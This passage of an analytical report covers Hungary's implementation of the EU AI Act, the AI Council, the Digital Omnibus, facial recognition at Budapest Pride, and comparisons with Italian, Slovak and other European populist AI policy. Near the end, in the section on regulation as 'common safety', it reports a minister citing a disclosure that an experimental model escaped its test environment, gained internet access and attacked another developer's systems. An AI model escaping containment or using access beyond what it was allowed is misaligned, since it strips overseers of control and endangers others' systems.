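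Viktor Vajda, deputy head of the state-owned Neumann Nonprofit Kft., had made a similar case three weeks earlier. According to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs' *AI and the Nation-State* (2025), he wanted Hungary to offer the best conditions for the companies that certify high-risk AI, so that they would do much of their European business there and make Hungary the "AI gateway of Europe".

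The plan was sensible for a small country, and it depended on the EU law that the government's politicians often criticised. Without common rules, a Hungarian certificate would be worth little in Germany or France. The risk is that if countries compete for approvals, a "flexible" authority may be tempted to be lenient and pass products that others would reject, and people across the EU would bear the consequences. Palkovics spoke about visibility and clarity and did not propose lower standards, but he did not explain how Hungary would avoid this risk.

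### Act LXXV of 2025

On 23 September 2025, fifteen days after Nagy's speech on over-regulation, the government submitted a bill to apply the AI Act, with Nagy as the responsible minister. Parliament passed it on 21 October as Act LXXV of 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 December, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was about four months after the EU's deadline. The Hungarian National Assembly's *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása* (2025), a research note for members of parliament, shows that Luxembourg and Poland were also late and were still working on their laws in September.

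The explanation attached to the bill, the Hungarian Government's *Az Európai Unió mesterséges intelligenciáról szóló rendeletének magyarországi végrehajtásáról* (2025), describes AI as important for competitiveness and says that the rules should protect citizens while encouraging lawful use. It contains none of the complaints about Brussels. It strongly emphasizes interpreting the rules consistently, since nobody had experience with such a law.

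The law divides the work as follows:

- The National Accreditation Authority is the notifying authority.
- The minister for enterprise development is the market-surveillance authority, and a department of the economy ministry was to do the work.
- The central bank supervises high-risk AI in financial services.
- The AI Council advises the government and issues recommendations, but cannot decide cases.

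The market-surveillance authority can order companies to stop breaking the law and fine them up to the AI Act's maximum of EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vajda described it as a single point of contact. If a case also concerns another regulator, the ministry must involve that regulator instead of turning the applicant away. CMS found it unclear how this would work in cases outside the normal market-surveillance procedures, such as those about data protection.

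The enforcer's independence was a more serious problem. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but Hungary's enforcer was a minister whose ministry also promoted AI and financed start-ups. This made the authority a poor check on the government's own use of AI, though the arrangement was not unusual. Italy also gave the task to government agencies, which critics there saw as a possible danger to human rights, and Spain's separate AI agency belongs to a ministry.

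The law also provides for a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that the AI Act requires every member state to have. Palkovics told the subcommittee that a company could try out its product there under supervision and, if the product failed, take it home and keep working on it without legal consequences. The state could reserve capacity on its supercomputers for this. The provisions took effect only on 2 August 2026, so Orbán's government never ran the sandbox.

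In December 2025 the central bank told banks and insurers to submit a plan for their use of AI by 30 June 2026, to inform customers when AI plays a part in a decision about them, and to offer human review.

Herman (2026), in *Az EU AI Act hazai implementációja*, concluded that Hungary had made notable progress with its institutions but that organisations still treated compliance largely as a formality. The finding on institutions is well supported. The finding on compliance is plausible, but it is more an expectation than a measurement, because Herman worked from laws, standards and the academic literature and did not survey companies.

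### The AI Council and the Digital Omnibus

The bill gave seats on the AI Council to the media, competition, data protection and tax authorities, the central bank, ministries, universities, an academy of sciences and an academy of arts. The prime minister appoints the chair for five years, although Palkovics became the first chair because he was commissioner. The council has no staff of its own. It helps enforce "the requirements of national sovereignty" in AI policy. It also writes the national AI strategy and provides independent quality assurance for it, which is contradictory because the council would be reviewing its own work.

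At its first meeting on 15 December 2025, the council (Magyar Mesterséges Intelligencia Tanács) unanimously declared its commitment to the aims and principles of the AI Act, including the classification by risk. It added that the rules must not sideline competitiveness and cited the Budapest Declaration as a point of reference. It also promised an ethics code within a year. Palkovics had told members of parliament that work on such a code had been under way practically since the AI Coalition was founded in 2018, but there was still no code in May 2026.

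The declaration's main objection concerned the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital laws. The Commission wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late. It also wanted its AI Office to supervise more systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Council agreed that the timetable should depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but opposed any centralisation that would unduly narrow the role of "sovereign" national authorities or stop them from considering national circumstances.

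The language of sovereignty is typical of Orbán's government, but the objection was also practical, because Hungary would have had less to offer companies as a place for quick and friendly approvals if Brussels supervised the most important systems. Other governments had similar concerns. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of comments from February 2026 and a growing desire among member states to regain control over sensitive parts of the text. Hungary was one of 21 countries that sent written comments on the next draft, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

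Negotiators reached a deal on changes to the AI Act on 6 May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). Hungary changed prime ministers between those two dates. The compromise revised the duties for high-risk systems and the rules on conformity assessment, sandboxes and AI training for staff. Although the package was meant to simplify the Act, negotiators also agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Council of the EU, 2026).

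### Facial recognition at Pride

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's bans took effect, the Hungarian parliament passed a law that let the police prohibit Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The government justified it as child protection, because an earlier law had restricted minors' exposure to portrayals of homosexuality.

The new law expanded police powers well beyond Pride. Previously, the police could use facial recognition for a petty offence only if it carried a custodial sentence. The law extended this to all petty offences, even jaywalking, according to *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The police also got a direct connection to the state's facial recognition system, which compares pictures with a government database.

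The AI Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as finding victims of serious crimes or preventing imminent threats. Even these uses require strict authorisation procedures. Lawyers argued in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* that the Hungarian law breached this ban. Attending a forbidden march is not among the exceptions, and the law contained no specific safeguards for police operations.

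The dispute was therefore about whether the Hungarian system counts as "real-time". It compares still images, for example from security cameras, and does not scan live video. Liberties, another civil rights group, replied that the ban still covers systems with a short delay, and that the direct connection would let the police quickly identify people during a protest. The AI Act's definition supports this reading, because it includes short delays to prevent evasion of the ban. However, the ban would not apply if the police matched the pictures days later.

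The Commission said it would examine the law, and a spokesperson said its legality would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, thought the law appeared to allow real-time use. Euronews (2025) reported that some experts doubted whether Hungary had the technical means to monitor the march.

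Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a very large crowd, and the police announced afterwards that they would not take action against participants. The law was still in place when Orbán's government lost power. The lawyers' case seems strong when police identify people during a march, but weak when they do so long afterwards. Even lawful use could deter people from protesting if they expect a fine. In 2022 Hungary had wanted to reserve real-time identification for the police, and with this law it extended police use of facial recognition to the most trivial offences. A minister of the same government later became responsible for enforcing the AI Act's ban.

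### Deepfakes in the 2026 campaign

Officials also warned about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of people. At the October 2025 subcommittee meeting, Palkovics joked that members might soon have to vote on whether the people in the room were real or avatars, and said this was already technically possible. Vajda called action against deepfakes crucial and noted that Italy had made them a criminal matter. The subcommittee's chair, Dániel Z. Kárpát of the opposition party Jobbik, had proposed a law against them. Fidesz nevertheless used AI-generated videos in its campaign for the April 2026 election. The AI Act could do little about this because its duty to label deepfakes applied only from August, four months after the vote.

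## Other European populists and Hungary's next government

Fidesz, Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy and France's National Rally all talked about sovereignty, and all voted for the AI Act when the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024. Some of what looks typical of Orbán's AI policy was therefore common among national-populist parties. Other parts of it were common among small countries, whoever governed them.

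Smer, the party of the Slovak prime minister Robert Fico, fits the national-populist label less well than the others. It comes from the left and still calls itself social democratic, but Europe's social democrats suspended it in 2023 after Fico agreed to govern with a nationalist party. His positions on migration and the war in Ukraine were close to Orbán's.

### The votes in Strasbourg and Brussels

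The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024, 2026) lists members by name. The second vote in the table set Parliament's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, the package that simplifies the AI Act.

| Party | AI Act, 13 March 2024 | Group in 2024 | Omnibus position, 26 March 2026 | Group in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | For (7 votes) | None | For | Patriots for Europe |
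| National Rally | For | Identity and Democracy | For | Patriots for Europe |
| Brothers of Italy | For | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | For | ECR |
| AfD | Abstained (9 votes) | Identity and Democracy | For | Europe of Sovereign Nations |
| Smer | For (2 votes) | None | For (5 votes) | None |

Fidesz left the European People's Party in 2021 and belonged to no group in 2024, so group discipline cannot explain its support for the AI Act. The other parties' groups were divided. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Identity and Democracy cast 41 votes for and one against, with 11 abstentions, nine of them from the AfD. The ECR cast 38 votes for and eight against, with 13 abstentions, including those of Spain's Vox.

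In March 2026 all the Patriots and ECR members who voted supported the omnibus position, and only two members of the AfD's group abstained. The position passed by 569 votes to 45, so this unity means little. The vote that day on a failed amendment to the article that sets the AI Act's dates of application is more informative. The amendment lost by 438 votes to 189. The three groups to the right of the European People's Party backed it without dissent, while Smer's five members abstained.

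None of Tisza's members voted on the omnibus position, although six had taken part in a vote on migration earlier that day. The Hungarian election was 17 days away, so they probably left to campaign.

The right was less united on the final text, which Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 20 Patriots for, six against and 51 abstaining. In the ECR, 13 voted for and 62 abstained. All 22 voting members of the AfD's group abstained. The National Rally almost certainly abstained as well, since 57 of the 73 French members who voted did so, but the group totals don't show how Fidesz voted. Abstention extended beyond the populists, as French liberals and socialists largely abstained too (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*).

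Before the vote, the Patriots had tried to have the agreement rejected, and lost by 468 votes to 135. They, the ECR, the AfD's group and the liberals of Renew Europe all complained that the simplification did not go far enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. But rejecting the deal would have made things harder for companies, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would then have applied from August 2026, more than a year earlier than under the deal. The motion therefore made sense only if the Patriots expected a better offer within weeks, or expected to lose.

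### Italy and Slovakia

Meloni's government treated the AI Act as a framework for its own legislation. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October, was the first broad national AI law in the EU to accompany the Act. It states that it creates no new duties for AI systems beyond those in the Act, and it deals mostly with matters the Act leaves to member states. Anyone who spreads a deepfake that causes unjust harm faces one to five years in prison. Children under 14 need their parents' consent to use AI, and judges cannot leave their decisions to it. The law also authorises up to EUR 1 billion of public venture capital for AI, cybersecurity and related technologies.

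The Italian law addresses sovereignty through procurement, encouraging public purchasing platforms to prefer suppliers that keep strategic data in data centres in Italy. It names no adversary, but the preference is aimed at dependence on foreign technology companies, not at the European Union. Meloni's warnings about AI have mostly concerned its effect on work and human dignity, and in 2024 she invited Pope Francis to speak to the G7 leaders about AI.

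The Slovak government explained its idea of sovereignty at more length in its AI vision, *Vízia AI pre Slovensko*, which the ministry for investment and informatisation (MIRRI) and the government's AI commissioner, Radoslav Štefánek, published in December 2025. The vision defines sovereignty as physical control over data. It argues that letting data about critical infrastructure or the security forces leave Slovakia would be a security hazard at a time of geopolitical instability, and that the state should therefore look into building its own secure cloud for such data.

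The vision presents the EU as an ally. It builds on a declaration on European digital sovereignty that Slovakia had signed, and describes the AI Act as the European rules of the game. It also gives a financial reason for going along with European plans, saying that countries unprepared for AI will lose access to a large part of EU funds. Slides for a workshop the following February, MIRRI's *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (2026), add that the Act sets rules for innovation without slowing it down.

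Much of the Slovak plan resembles Hungary's renewed strategy of three months earlier. Slovakia also chose to fine-tune open models on national data rather than build a large model from scratch, under what the vision calls a "sovereign adaptation layer". It also had an AI commissioner, hoped to attract data centres with its energy mix, and wanted a national collection of training texts. The simpler explanation for these similarities is that both countries are small, industrial and short of money, although the governments may have copied each other. Neither could afford to compete with American companies on general models, so both looked for cheaper ways to keep some control.

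The vision is more candid than anything the Orbán government published about its own record. It accuses the Slovak state of "ministerial feudalism", with each ministry buying AI on its own, and describes the public registers as full of "dirty" data that needs cleaning before use in machine learning. It proposes regional cooperation with Austria, the Czech Republic and Poland, including on very large AI data centres, but omits Hungary despite Fico's friendship with Orbán.

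Slovakia was slower than Hungary to turn its plans into law. In December 2025, when most of Hungary's Act LXXV took effect, the Slovak ministry was still drafting an equivalent law, which it hoped to have in force by the end of 2026. The vision was supposed to become a binding national strategy by the middle of 2026, but on 18 June Štefánek was still explaining why the country needed one, in Štefánek and Fitoš (2026), *Národná stratégia pre umelú inteligenciu (NAIS)*. The cabinet had meanwhile approved a new advisory council for digital transformation and AI, according to TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026). The education ministry was also expanding its cooperation with OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so Slovak sovereignty depended on American technology about as much as Hungarian sovereignty did.

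### The AfD and the National Rally

The AfD, which has never governed Germany, came closest to rejecting a European approach to AI altogether. After the vote on the AI Act, its MEP Markus Buchheit said he supported regulating AI in principle, but that "it is not the EU but the States themselves" that should do it. He argued that the EU is too sluggish for such a fast technology and takes too little account of national circumstances (Brussels Signal, *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*, 2024).

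Buchheit had a point about speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. His claim that nation states could compete better with the internet giants is much less convincing. A company can more easily ignore one country's rules than those of a market of 450 million people, and 27 different sets of rules would be hardest on small European developers, who cannot pay lawyers in every capital. The Orbán government understood this in practice when it tried to attract companies with quick approvals valid across the EU.

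Buchheit disagreed with Fidesz much more sharply about surveillance. When Parliament debated its first position on the AI Act in 2023, he attacked members of the European People's Party who wanted to let police use live facial recognition in emergencies. He called them "authoritarian and Chinese CP-lite", a reference to the Chinese Communist Party, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*. One politician's statements are weaker evidence than a party programme, but these fit the AfD's suspicion of a state it does not run.

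The National Rally has not governed France either, so it has no record in office to compare. Its votes show that it accepted the AI Act in 2024 and wanted to loosen it two years later, as did Fidesz and Brothers of Italy. The votes do not show whether it sees Brussels or the American companies as the greater threat to France's digital sovereignty.

### What set Fidesz apart

Neither the Italian law nor the Slovak vision contains anything like Orbán's claim that the EU was "worthless" in the AI race. The comparison is slightly unfair, because politicians' speeches are usually harsher than ministries' official documents, and the explanation attached to Hungary's AI law was as polite as the Italian and Slovak texts. Still, Orbán's government was openly contemptuous of the EU's role while making heavy use of EU money and law, and it did this more visibly than the Italian and Slovak governments.

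The use of AI against political opponents is a more important difference. Fidesz's MEPs voted for the AI Act and its ban on real-time identification, and a year later their party passed the law that let the police use facial recognition against people at banned Pride marches. Opposition parties can object to surveillance more easily, and nobody knows what the AfD would do with the same powers. But Fidesz chose to expand those powers when it was in government, and its choice had nothing to do with Hungary's size or competition with America.

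### What the Magyar government kept

Magyar's government, in office since May 2026, made Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, responsible for AI policy. This resembles the arrangement before late 2022, when a single ministry was in charge.

Gergely (2026) reported in *A magyar kormány is a mesterséges intelligencia felé fordult* that on 16 July Tanács announced a EUR 500 million AI programme and Hungary's entry into the EU's scheme for AI gigafactories. The EU plans seven gigafactories, which are very large data centres for developing AI. Hungary joined a Polish-led consortium that already included the Baltic states. Researchers, companies and public bodies are supposed to get access.

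The Hungarian state is putting in EUR 125 million, according to Népszava's *Félmilliárd euróval lép pályára Magyarország az AI-versenyben* (2026), and a long-term loan on favourable terms raises the total to EUR 500 million. At that week's exchange rate, the total was about HUF 180 billion, slightly more than the Orbán government had expected to spend on its whole 2020 strategy over a decade. The state's own share, about HUF 45 billion, is one and a half times the AI-specific spending that Ferenczy could trace up to early 2025. This share is still only a commitment, and Hungary has in the past announced computers years before buying them.

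The reasons for the programme would have been familiar to Palkovics or to Márton Nagy, Orbán's economy minister: Europe is behind the United States and China, Hungary has to be part of the race, and that takes computing power. Teraz.sk's *Magyar v Dubline* (2026) reports that Magyar complained in Dublin in November that the EU was lagging markedly in AI, the day after he had discussed the subject with his government's development cabinet. Orbán had concluded from the same diagnosis that Hungary should enter the race independently, whereas Magyar's government had by then put its largest AI investment into a European project.

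### Could Hungary host a large data centre?

Levente Szabados, a data scientist who teaches at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, told Népszava that joining the scheme was a positive and necessary step, but that data centres alone would not bring a breakthrough. He said Hungary also needs data, which it more or less has, and people who know how to use the machines. The newspaper added that Hungary could hardly host such a facility on its own because its power grid could not support it. Szabados said Hungary joined Poland because the facility needs a strong energy supply and cooling.

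The objection contradicts Palkovics's view that Hungary's energy mix suited large data centres. Népszava gave no figures, but the European Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, or 2 to 3% of Hungary's peak demand of more than 7,000 megawatts. Hungary could probably supply that much power, but delivering it to one place is harder because it requires a very large grid connection, and the country's new battery factories need large connections too. The objection to a gigafactory is therefore plausible, but Népszava exaggerated when it claimed in its headline that the grid could not support even one data centre.

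Szabados thought the new infrastructure could make Hungarian public bodies less dependent on American providers. By the Slovak definition, though, a state is sovereign only if it physically controls its data, and Hungary would not control a shared data centre in Poland. That matters little for most research and business uses. For tax files or police data, the government would still need a secure cloud in Hungary, which Orbán's AI Council had also wanted.

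Szabados also warned that computers in this field become outdated very quickly. Komondor, the supercomputer in Debrecen, was already out of date for commercial purposes when it was finished, and he said that today's AI projects do not run on it. The gigafactory could also be out of date when it is finished if construction takes long. Hungarian users will probably also have to share computing time on it with users from the other countries.

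### Regulation as "common safety"

The new government differed from Orbán's more in its tone on EU rules than in its economic aims. In July 2026, after the EU had adopted the omnibus, Tanács wrote that regulation was a basic tool of common safety, not an administrative burden (Ancsy 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Ten months earlier, Nagy had put over-regulation first among the obstacles to AI in Europe.

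To support his view, Tanács cited OpenAI's disclosure the week before that an experimental model had escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity test, gained internet access and attacked another AI developer's systems. He treated such fears as a matter for government, whereas Palkovics had left them to philosophers and theologians. At a conference on the philosophy of AI at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in October, Tanács said that politics should support innovation while keeping human decisions, safety and responsibility at the centre, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Az AI fejlődése új lehetőségeket, de új felelősséget is jelent* (2026).

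The change in practice is smaller so far. The amendment that Tanács welcomed postpones many of the duties he was defending:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 to comply.
- High-risk AI built into products has until August 2028.
- Member states have until August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes.
- The new ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material applies from December 2026.

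Orbán's AI Council had also wanted to delay the timetable until technical standards were ready. The new government will show its attitude more clearly when it has to fine a company, or when the Commission objects to something Hungary wants to do.

### The strategy, the AI Council and the commissioner

It is unclear what the Magyar government has done with the institutions it inherited. The AI Council exists under Act LXXV of 2025, so abolishing it or changing its tasks requires a vote in parliament, where Tisza has more than two-thirds of the seats. The previous government adopted the renewed strategy and created the post of AI commissioner by its own decision, so a new cabinet can drop or replace them without a vote in parliament. With a minister for science and technology in charge, a separate commissioner is less necessary.

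The strategy's targets, especially the 15% gain in GDP, are a more urgent problem than its formal status. Tanács could keep most of the strategy's pillars, which any Hungarian government would probably choose, and replace the GDP target with measurable ones.

### Fidesz in opposition

Orbán remained the leader of Fidesz after the defeat. In Brussels on 17 June 2026, the day after the final omnibus vote, he said that the party's foreign policy would not change and that it would stay committed to a "patriotic" Europe. He argued that the EU had produced only failures, according to Népszava's *Orbán Viktor* (2026). The Patriots' attempt to stop the omnibus the day before is consistent with this position. Fidesz belongs to that group and, being out of government, no longer has to apply the rules it criticises.

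The pro-Fidesz press has continued to criticize Brussels over AI. In July the daily Magyar Nemzet contrasted the EU's pride in the AI Act with the European Parliament's plan to give its staff official access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Odrobina, 2026, *Brüsszeli csavar*). The contrast is weaker than the newspaper suggested, because the Act was not meant to stop people from using such models. It is still unclear whether Fidesz itself will develop an AI policy beyond this criticism.
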